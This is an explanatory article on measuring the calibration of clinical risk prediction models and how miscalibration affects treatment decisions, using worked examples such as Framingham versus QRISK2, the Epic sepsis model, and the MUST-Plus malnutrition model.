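A newer approach is to decide how narrow the confidence intervals should be and work out how many patients that requires. For the O:E ratio of a well-calibrated model, the standard error of the logarithm is about √((1 − event rate)/events). With an event rate of 22%, as in the thrombosis example, 302 events give a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1. The calibration slope needs considerably more. Snell and colleagues calculated these requirements for the thrombosis model:

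| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 385 | 85 |
| O:E ratio (log scale) | 0.2 | 1,379 | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 2,430 | 531 |

With 100 events, the interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46, so a study that found a perfect slope of 1 could not rule out a slope of 0.8, which would mean the predicted risks were clearly too extreme. With 200 events, the average width was still 0.33. A study can therefore be large enough to measure discrimination well but far too small to measure calibration.

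A calibration slope is hard to estimate precisely when a model gives nearly everyone a similar risk, even with many events. In one set of simulations with very little spread in predicted risk, the interval for the slope was wider than 1 with about 500 events.

Riley and colleagues chose a sample of 949 patients with 408 events for the covid-19 model, which gives a slope interval of width 0.3. With that sample, the simulated curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at most predicted risks. Narrowing the slope interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients with 918 events, and the curves would still differ by 5 to 10 points. The team thought this improvement was hard to justify given the cost of recruiting so many people. These sample sizes are for testing one model, and Snell and colleagues expect that comparing two models directly would need more patients.

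### Rare events

As noted earlier, ECE looks small for rare events because it is measured in absolute percentage points. A larger test set does not solve this problem. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to encode hospital records, includes predicting death between 24 and 48 hours after admission. Its test data contain 85,057 hospital stays and 238 deaths, an event rate of 0.28%. A model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an ECE of 0.0028. So would a model that doubled every patient's true risk, because its error for each patient would equal that patient's true risk, and these risks average 0.28%. This ECE rounds to 0.003, which looks excellent next to the 0.041 in the earlier example.

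With this many stays, gaps due to chance would add almost nothing to either figure. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio shows the problem. It would be 0.5 for the doubled risks, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.57, and infinite for the zero predictions, because the expected number of deaths would be zero.

Some outcomes in the same benchmark are even rarer. Severe hypernatraemia (dangerously high blood sodium) occurred in 16 of 59,502 eligible stays, so predicting zero risk for everyone would give an ECE of 0.0003. Dividing ECE by the event rate makes such figures easier to judge. The result is 1, or 100%, for both the zero predictions and the doubled risks.

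An overall average can also hide large errors in the smaller class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which tests models that classify clinical conditions, reports much larger calibration errors for the positive class (condition present) than for the negative class, regardless of how many groups the predictions were divided into. Using more groups revealed more local errors but made the estimates noisier, especially for uncommon conditions.

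### How often tests detect miscalibration

Real data cannot show how often a calibration test misses miscalibration, because nobody knows the patients' true risks. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients with known risks. The study, which Ebrahim registered in October 2026 before the main run, compares several kinds of prediction model and applies 11 tests to their predictions. When the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the tests wrongly rejected them about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

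When the true ICI was 0.01, meaning that predictions were off by one percentage point on average, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected the miscalibration in 35% of cases. EDGE, a newer test that Ebrahim helped to develop, detected it in 40%, as did the much older Cox test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Improving on Hosmer-Lemeshow therefore does not require the new method. The best test at this level detected the miscalibration in 56% of cases, using the patients' characteristics as well as their predicted risks. At a true ICI of 0.05, Hosmer-Lemeshow detected it in about 94% of cases, and the Cox test and EDGE in 98%. A test of calibration-in-the-large alone detected it in only 66%, because that test misses errors that cancel out across patients.

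The 35% detection rate comes from a single curve of rejection against true ICI, which Ebrahim fitted to all the models and scenarios together. The event rates were 3%, 10% and 30%, and the test sets had 3,334 patients at the lowest rate and 1,000 at the others, enough for at least 100 expected events. If every prediction were one percentage point too high, a simple test of the average risk would, by a rough calculation, detect the error about nine times in ten with a 3% event rate and 3,334 patients, but about one time in ten with a 30% event rate and 1,000 patients. The pooled 35% can therefore be far from the detection rate in a particular study, in either direction.

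Passing a test was weak evidence of good calibration, even after recalibration. Ebrahim recalibrated models that had failed the Cox test and then applied EDGE. Only about half of the models that EDGE did not reject were adequately calibrated, which the study defined as a true ICI of at most 0.015 (0.0045 when the event rate was 3%).

### When two models seem equally well calibrated

When a study finds "no difference in calibration" between two models, they may be equally well calibrated, or the study may have had too few patients or too coarse a measure to tell them apart. A p-value above 0.05 is compatible with both explanations. A confidence interval for the difference, calculated on the same patients, is much more useful. If the interval for a difference in ICI runs from −0.002 to 0.003, any real difference is probably small, but an interval from −0.03 to 0.04 does not rule out a larger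 one. Researchers can usually get such an interval by resampling the patients many times, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one mathematically for a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

Researchers should also state, before they see the results, how large a difference would matter. Ebrahim's margin was 0.01 in ICI, or 0.003 when the event rate was 3%. Two models counted as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay within the margin. Even this was lenient, because in 12 of the 48 main scenarios the predictions of a logistic regression counted as equivalent to the true risks, which no model can improve on.

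Either margin would be useless for the hospital deaths in Lee and colleagues' data, because a model that predicted zero for everyone would be within 0.003 of a perfect one. Ebrahim's smaller margin is a tenth of the event rate, and the same proportion of the death rate in Lee's data would be about 0.0003.

Because ECE does not show the direction of errors, anyone claiming that calibration is unchanged should also compare the calibration slopes, with their own intervals and margin, and show both calibration curves. ECE can also rank methods differently from other measures. In the text and image experiments of *JUCAL* (2026), one method came second overall on the other measures but was among the worst on ECE.

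If the models are neural networks, the comparison also needs several training runs. Training starts from random values, set by a number called the seed, so the same procedure can produce noticeably different models. Lee and colleagues trained six models for each encoding, using three seeds with each of two network designs. With one encoding, the six models' AUROC for profound hyponatraemia (very low blood sodium) ranged from 0.648 to 0.747. All six were tested on the same patients, who had 29 stays with the event. With only one model per encoding, researchers could mistake this variation for an effect of the encoding, or miss a real effect because of it.

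Resampling patients does not capture the variation between training runs, so Lee and colleagues calculated two sets of intervals, one from the differences between matched training runs and one by resampling patients. When resampling, they kept each patient's stays together because 75% of the test stays belonged to patients with more than one. Across 136 comparisons of AUROC or rank correlation, 90 of the intervals from resampling patients excluded zero, compared with 74 of those from the training runs. The benchmark's main comparisons do not include calibration, but the same two sources of uncertainty apply to a difference in calibration slope or ICI.

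## How does poor calibration harm patients when predictions guide treatment?

A calibration error changes a patient's care when it moves the predicted risk across the threshold for treatment. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, overestimating a 1% risk as 3% makes no difference, but overestimating a 4% risk as 12% leads to treatment. The harm then depends on how bad it is to treat someone unnecessarily or to leave someone who needs treatment untreated.

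### Where the decision threshold comes from

Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and does harm H to a patient who would not have had it anyway. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger. The two are equal at the decision threshold t, where

t/(1 − t) = H/B

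At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. Anyone who treats patients whose risk is 10% or more is therefore assuming that failing to treat a patient who needs treatment is nine times as bad as treating one who does not. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) applies this to prostate cancer. A man whose threshold for a biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 5%, he would consider it 19 times as harmful.

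This reasoning works only if p is the real risk. If a patient's predicted risk is 10% but the real risk is 3%, the expected harm and expected benefit of treatment look equal, but the expected harm is actually about 3.6 times the expected benefit.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio to add up the results of many decisions. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least t, then

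net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of treated patients who would have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number of treated patients who would not. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless treatments cancel out one needed treatment. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

In this example, there are 1,000 patients and the treatment threshold is a 10% risk. The real risk is 4% for 700 of them, 12% for 200 and 30% for 100, so without treatment 28, 24 and 30 patients in these groups would have the event. The table compares three models, which predict the correct risks, three times the correct risks and a quarter of the correct risks.

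| Predicted risks | Patients treated | Needed treatments | Needless treatments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (4%, 12%, 30%) | 300 | 54 | 246 | 0.027 |
| Tripled (12%, 36%, 90%) | 1,000 | 82 | 918 | −0.020 |
| Divided by four (1%, 3%, 7.5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models rank the patients in the same order and have an AUROC of 0.72. But the tripled risks put every patient above the treatment threshold, and treating them all is worse than treating no one. The low risks put every patient below the threshold, so the 54 patients the correct model would have selected for treatment go untreated.

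*Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* suggests that net benefit is easier to understand as a count. A net benefit of 0.027 is equivalent to 27 needed treatments per 1,000 patients with no needless ones. The 0.047 difference in net benefit between the correct and the tripled risks is equivalent to 47 needed treatments per 1,000.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in a way that shows where calibration comes in:

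net benefit = s × (r − t)/(1 − t)

Here s is the share of patients treated and r is the event rate among them. A model is better than treating no one if r is above the threshold, which is 10% in this example. The correct risks give an r of 18%, but the tripled risks lower it to 8.2% because 700 low-risk patients are also treated. A model is better than treating everyone only if the event rate among the untreated patients is below the threshold.

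### Decision curves

People weigh harms differently, so a single threshold rarely suits everyone. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. For the example, three points on each curve are as follows, in net benefit per 1,000 patients:

| | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
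| Correct risks | 41.1 | 26.7 | 12.5 |
| Tripled risks | 33.7 | −20.0 | −7.5 |
| Risks divided by four | 26.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 33.7 | −20.0 | −147.5 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct risks do best at every threshold. Using the tripled risks is worse than treating no one at thresholds of 10% and 20%. Using the low risks is worse than treating everyone at a threshold of 5%, because doctors would treat only the 100 patients at highest risk, and 5.8% of the other 900 would have the event. Hoessly explains that overestimation is most likely to make a model worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the event rate (8.2% here), and underestimation is most likely to make it worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the event rate.

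Some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" only if it makes a model worse than these default policies. By that definition, the low risks do no harm at a threshold of 10%, since they give the same result as treating no one. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* argues for a wider definition that also covers cases where correcting the risks would bring a substantial improvement. The wider definition is better for a hospital that already uses a model, because its realistic alternative is usually to fix the model. In this example, fixing it would be worth 27 needed treatments per 1,000 patients.

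### Two heart-risk scores in Britain

The comparison of QRISK2 and Framingham mentioned earlier shows this with real data. In *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, Collins and Altman (2012) applied both scores to records from 364 general practices. They used a version of Framingham adapted by NICE, which issues treatment guidance for England's health service. At the time, British doctors considered a 10-year risk of 20% or more high. QRISK2 classified 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as high risk, while Framingham classified 206.

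Van Calster and colleagues use this comparison as an example of two scores that rank patients about equally well, but the AUROCs they give are not comparable because the QRISK2 figure is for men and the Framingham figure is for women, as the tables in Collins and Altman show. Among men, the AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for Framingham, and among women it was 0.802 and 0.776. QRISK2 therefore ranked patients slightly better in both sexes, so someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the right score.

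The example still works, because Framingham's worse ranking explains only a small part of the difference in the number of men selected. Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages, so its 20% threshold was in effect a threshold of about 15%. When Collins and Altman lowered the QRISK2 threshold to 15%, QRISK2 selected 191 men per 1,000. Of these, 27 had a recorded cardiovascular event during follow-up, the same number as among the 206 men per 1,000 selected by Framingham. Worse ranking therefore accounts for roughly 15 of the 96 extra men per 1,000 that Framingham selected, and overestimation accounts for most of the rest.

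*Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008), which introduced QRISK2, found that 41% of the 112,156 people whom Framingham classed as high-risk would have been low-risk on QRISK2. These reclassified patients had an observed 10-year risk of 16.6%, below the guideline's 20% threshold for treatment. Collins and Altman concluded that, at this threshold, the version of Framingham they evaluated had no clinical benefit for men or women. For men, using QRISK2 instead would identify five more cases per 1,000 without increasing unnecessary treatment.

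NICE withdrew its recommendation of Framingham in 2010. British general practitioners now use QRISK3, or QRISK2 if their software does not yet include QRISK3, and Scotland has its own score, ASSIGN. In the United States, this year's cholesterol guidance uses the PREVENT equations, according to iatroX's summary for clinicians, *Dyslipidemia and statin-based prevention* (2026).

The treatment threshold has also fallen. NICE's *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, a quality standard updated in 2025, calls for statins or similar drugs from a 10-year risk of 10%. Most of the people whom Framingham wrongly put above 20% would qualify for treatment today on their real risk. They were overtreated only if 20% was the right threshold, which NICE no longer accepts.

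### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found poor calibration and an AUROC of only 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

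Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. One of the researchers attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The later evidence is closer to the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. The review covers 22 studies of Epic's models and more than 2.3 million patients, but it pools only AUROCs, so it cannot show how well calibrated any of the models are.

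The main problem with the first version was weak ranking of patients (AUROC 0.63), not poor calibration. Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order cannot help a model find more sepsis cases without also flagging more patients who do not have sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). In that study's test on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the second version had much better discrimination, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But its scores were not comparable across health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 in Michigan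 and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |

These scores, like the ward model's, run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities. If they were calibrated probabilities, the share of flagged patients with sepsis would be higher than the cut-off, because every flagged patient has a score at or above it. The share was lower in all four systems, though only slightly in Michigan. Hoessly's condition implies that a doctor who read the score as a percentage and used these cut-offs as decision thresholds would have done worse than one who ignored the alerts.

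In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected calibration error was 0.05. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, so giving every visit a score of zero would have produced a lower error, 0.029. Dutta and colleagues call the calibration relatively poor and found a net benefit only at low thresholds.

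By their figures, an alert at a cut-off of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis. Acting on the alert therefore does more good than harm if missing a case is more than 7.8 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up. That seems plausible if the work-up is a nurse's visit and a blood test, but much less plausible if every alert leads to strong antibiotics.

The number of false alerts also depends on how one counts them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version without local training in three Massachusetts hospitals, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a prediction within eight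 hours.

### Demonstrated and inferred harm

None of these studies shows that poor calibration injured a patient. The Framingham comparison applied two formulas to old records and did not follow men who took statins because of a wrong score. Staff in Dutta and colleagues' study could not see the sepsis scores, so the scores could not have affected anyone's care. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the alerts were live, but did not measure the alerts' effect on deaths or other outcomes.

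According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has shown a possible improvement in patients' outcomes with the Epic model. It compared periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis afterwards. This is weak evidence of benefit because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's care improves. Still, a badly calibrated model can be useful if it draws attention to the right patients.

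The harm is therefore inferred, and the strength of the inference depends on how much is known about the treatment. It is fairly strong for statins. The doctors' magazine Pulse reports NICE's estimates of how many people out of every 1,000 taking a statin avoid heart disease or a stroke over 10 years: about 20 if their risk is 5%, 40 if it is 10% and 70 if it is 20%. If a model predicted a risk below 10% for 1,000 people whose real risk was 20%, and none of them took a statin as a result, about 70 would have an illness that the drug would have prevented. Overestimating risk inflates the expected benefit, so a patient with a real risk of 10% who is told 20% will think the drug is nearly twice as likely to help as it is.

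The inference is weaker for heart surgery, where the choice is often between an operation, a less invasive procedure and drugs. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, warn that if a model ranks patients well but gives the wrong numerical risks, doctors could deny surgery to patients who would benefit or operate on others who should have avoided it. EuroSCORE II, one of the most widely used surgical risk scores, substantially underestimates deaths when surgeons repair a sudden tear in the wall of the aorta near the heart. But most of these patients would die without the operation, so a higher, more accurate estimate might not change the decision. Working out the harm from an inaccurate score therefore also requires knowing what doctors would have done with an accurate one.

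### When miscalibration changes no decision

Some calibration errors don't affect treatment. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose a model's only error is to predict 90% instead of 30% for the 100 patients at highest risk. The ECE is 0.06, which is large, but at a threshold of 10% doctors still treat the same people. Now suppose the only error is to predict 9% for the 200 patients whose real risk is 12%. The ECE is 0.006, a tenth as large, but all 200 lose their treatment, and 24 of them would have the event.

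A difference between true and predicted risk lowers net benefit only if it moves someone across the treatment threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* therefore overstates this when it says that any such difference lowers net benefit. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* more carefully describes net benefit as especially sensitive to miscalibration for risks close to the threshold.

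Errors close to the threshold t change many decisions, but each wrong decision may do little harm. For a patient with real risk p, a wrong decision lowers net benefit by |p − t| / (1 − t). Withholding treatment from the 200 patients at 12% lowers net benefit by only 4.4 per 1,000 patients, because treatment was barely worthwhile at that risk. Treating the 700 patients at 4%, as the tripled risks would, lowers it by 46.7. The most harmful errors are large ones that move many patients across the threshold.

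Calibration also matters less when a model only ranks patients for a fixed number of places. If a clinic can offer extra nursing visits to 100 of the 1,000 patients, all three models in the first table will select the same 100. Hospitals use the Epic score in a similar way when they choose a cut-off by checking how many alerts it produces and how many are correct. A score of 25 does not have to mean a 25% risk, as long as the hospital knows what that score has meant for its own patients. But the cut-off may not suit another hospital or another group of patients in the same one. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alerts was 9 overall and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A cut-off may also stop working as patients and treatments change.

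The argument is weaker when people use the predicted risk for anything other than ranking or a single yes-or-no decision. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation. There is no agreed threshold for treatment, and each couple weighs the chance of a baby against the strain and side effects. A model that greatly overestimates that chance gives couples false hope and may expose the woman to side effects for little reason, however well it ranks couples.

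Health authorities also use risk scores to compare surgeons and hospitals, Magouliotis and colleagues report, by checking how many of their patients died against the number the score predicted. If the score underestimates risk for the sickest patients, a hospital that accepts many of them will seem to have too many deaths, even if its surgeons are as good as those elsewhere.

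## Can a well-calibrated model still do harm?

In the examples so far, harm came from wrong predictions. Correct predictions can also lead to harm, because doctors act on them and their actions change the outcome. Predictions can also be correct on average but wrong for particular groups of patients.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the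 patients it was helping.

The numbers in the table are made up. In this example, radiotherapy has no effect on survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

| Tumour growth | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors before | Survivors after |
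|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The model was perfectly calibrated on past patients, but using it causes 20 additional deaths. Its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 once it is in use, because the two groups then differ more. Anyone monitoring only discrimination would think the model had improved.

A calibration check would detect a problem here, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, not the predicted 40%. But the hospital might conclude that the prediction was too high and update the model to predict 20%. The new model would be perfectly calibrated even though patients would still be dying for lack of treatment.

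The proof assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, doctors always follow the threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital then reserves a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUROC cannot fall. A rise is a bad sign if the hospital used to treat everyone, because it means that patients with a poor outlook are doing even worse. It is a good sign if the hospital used to treat no one, because it means that patients with a good outlook are doing even better. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful cases arose without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

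A useful model can also appear poorly calibrated. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If staff give high-risk patients extra help and it works, the predictions turn out too high. Statins would lower a 10-year risk of 20% to about 13%, by the NICE estimates quoted earlier. A model that correctly predicted 20% without treatment would then seem to overestimate risk by about half, and a hospital that dropped it for that reason would lose a useful model.

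### Models that stay calibrated after deployment

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nothing that matters for the predicted outcome. With one yes-or-no feature, each predicted risk belongs to one kind of patient. If the prediction was right before and is still right, that kind of patient has the event as often as before. Either their treatment did not change, or the change had no effect.

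The paper's abstract calls such models "useless for decision-making", while its highlights use the more cautious "may be useless". The cautious version is better, because a model can be valuable without changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose the hospital had used tumour growth to withdraw radiotherapy from the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed the same, the model would have stayed calibrated, and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

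The result also weakens when several kinds of patients share a predicted risk. Suppose 200 untreated patients have a correct predicted risk of 30%, and doctors start treating them all. If the treatment lowers the risk to 10% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the other half, the event rate is still 30%. The model stays calibrated, even though the first half has 20 fewer events and the second half has 20 more. If a model is exactly calibrated before and after a change in treatment, and the mix of predicted risks stays the same, the average rate of the predicted event has not changed, however many features the model uses.

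Calibration is never exact in practice. If a model leads doctors to treat patients who account for 20% of events, and treatment prevents a quarter of those, events fall by 5%. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio then falls from 1 to 0.95, a change that a study with about 300 events could not reliably detect. Sicker patients arriving at the same time can also hide a real benefit. Stable calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless, and equally weak evidence that it is safe.

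### Predictions that reflect past treatment

The threshold rule in the previous section needs the risk a patient would have without treatment, which most models do not predict. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) explain that developers usually work with records in which some patients already received the treatment. If developers ignore this, the model predicts risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors keep treating such patients as before.

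A well-known example is a model from the 1990s that predicted death from pneumonia, intended to find low-risk patients who could stay at home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had given earlier asthma patients intensive care that worked. The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care, but using it to send new patients with asthma home could have killed some of them.

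QRISK3 has a milder version of the problem because it does not account for statins that people started during follow-up. Suppose a group has a 10-year risk of 12% without statins, half of them start taking the drug soon after assessment, and it cuts their risk by 40%. The group's event rate will be 9.6%. A model that predicts 9.6% is perfectly calibrated, but it puts similar new patients below NICE's 10% threshold even though their untreated risk is 12%.

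Adding treatment as an input does not solve this. PREDICT, a New Zealand model for cardiovascular disease (unrelated to PREVENT), has an input for blood pressure drugs. van Geloven and colleagues used it on a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, and got a five-year risk of 15%. When they changed the drug input to "no", the risk fell to 11%. Stopping the drugs would not lower her risk. The prediction is higher with the drugs because people who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and is not in the model. Both predictions could still be well calibrated for the patients they describe.

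A similar problem arises because developers sometimes build a model using only patients who had the treatment. The original EuroSCORE, for example, was based on patients who had heart surgery. It left out patients whom surgeons had decided not to operate on, and those patients may differ in ways the score does not record. Its predictions may therefore not hold for patients when surgeons are still deciding whether to operate.

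A doctor's beliefs about how past patients were treated also affect how they interpret a prediction. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer patient with a predicted survival of two months. If past patients had little treatment, aggressive treatment might help. If they had the most aggressive treatment available, palliative care is probably kinder. The paper also simulates a perfectly rational doctor who chooses between two doses of a drug after seeing a model's prediction. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the drug works, the prediction corrected the mistake and patients did better. When the doctor was wrong about the doses past patients had received, patients could do worse than with no model at all. Real doctors do not reason like this simulated one, but the result shows that a correct model can lead to harm even when the doctor using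 it reasons perfectly.

### Opposite errors in subgroups

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 8% and another 1,000 a risk of 14%. Half the patients in each group have kidney disease, which is not one of the model's inputs.

| Predicted risk | Events with kidney disease | Events without kidney disease | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60 of 500 (12%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
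| 14% | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its ECE is 0.05 both among patients with kidney disease and among those without it. At a treatment threshold of 10%, 500 patients with kidney disease go untreated although their real risk is 12%, and 500 patients without it receive treatment although their real risk is 8%.

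Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for groups of patients whose predictions were wrong on average, without choosing the groups in advance. They trained a random forest to predict the outcome, used it to group similar patients, and measured the average error in each group on separate data. One test used synthetic data based on a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The team converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the observed average was 1.36, but predictions were too low by an average of 0.78 conditions in the sickest group, which made up a third of the data, and too high in the other four groups.

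The same study shows why correcting the overall error may not be enough. APACHE IVa, a score for intensive care patients, predicted that 11.0% would die in hospital, and 8.1% did. In a low-risk group containing half the stays, it predicted 5.4% against an observed 2.4%. In a moderate-risk group, it was nearly right, at 5.7% against 5.4%. Scaling every prediction down to fix the overall average would lower the moderate-risk group's prediction to about 4.2%, an underestimate. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

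Calibration checks cannot detect a badly chosen outcome. The commercial score's cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the score understated how much care they needed. Researchers found the error only when they compared the score with how ill patients were.

### The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai

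Since 2020, five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used a random forest called MUST-Plus to predict malnutrition. Dietitians use its daily predictions to decide whom to assess first. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions with the dietitians' diagnoses. They recalibrated the model on about 50,000 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023, 23% of whom had malnutrition.

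The AUROC was 0.81, and discrimination did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. Calibration was poor for everyone and worst for women. The last two columns of the table follow from the intercepts that Liou and colleagues report.

| Patients | ICI before | ICI after | Real risk at a predicted 50%, before | Real risk at a predicted 50%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.02 | 24% | 46% |
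| Black | 0.17 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| Men | 0.15 | 0.02 | 29% | 50% |
| Women | 0.24 | 0.01 | 18% | 47% |

Recalibration removed most of the error in all four groups. The reported figures imply that the team fitted a separate correction for each group, because a single correction would have shifted women's and men's predictions in the same way and left the gap between them. By a rough calculation, a predicted risk of 50% after a single correction would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 41% for women and 56% for men.

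The better-calibrated model also missed far more cases. Sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients it flagged, fell from 75% to 35% overall and to 27% among women. This is probably because the cut-offs for flagging a patient, which ranged from 44% to 58% depending on the hospital, stayed the same. Before recalibration, a 50% cut-off selected women whose real risk was above about 18%. After recalibration, it selected only those above about 47%. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if missing a malnourished patient is no worse than sending a dietitian unnecessarily, which is hard to believe. Lowering the cut-offs would recover most of the lost cases, but a hospital that recalibrated the model without lowering them would harm patients.

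The size of the original error is uncertain. Liou and colleagues used each patient's highest prediction during the stay, which makes overestimation look worse. They also included only patients whom a dietitian had assessed, and the model influenced who was assessed.

### Multicalibration and equal error rates

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the average prediction to be close to the event rate within every group on a chosen list, at every level of predicted risk. Groups can overlap, so the same patient may count among women, Asian patients and Asian women. The algorithm searches for a group and a range of predictions where the average prediction and the event rate differ by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions to close the gap, and repeats until no such gap remains. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes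 an early medical use, in which researchers matched a model's predictions to published death rates by age and sex.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested the method on models that predicted hospital admission, using 160,016 emergency department visits in Boston. The average ECE across groups defined by both race or ethnicity and gender fell from 0.083 to 0.065 when the algorithm treated the two characteristics together, but only to 0.074 when it treated them separately. The AUROC hardly changed.

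An error of 0.065 is still well above the study's tolerance of 0.01. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because ECE is biased upward in small groups, and only 427 visits were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Checking a finished model is also difficult in theory, because measuring its multicalibration error can take more computation than building a multicalibrated model (*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, 2026).

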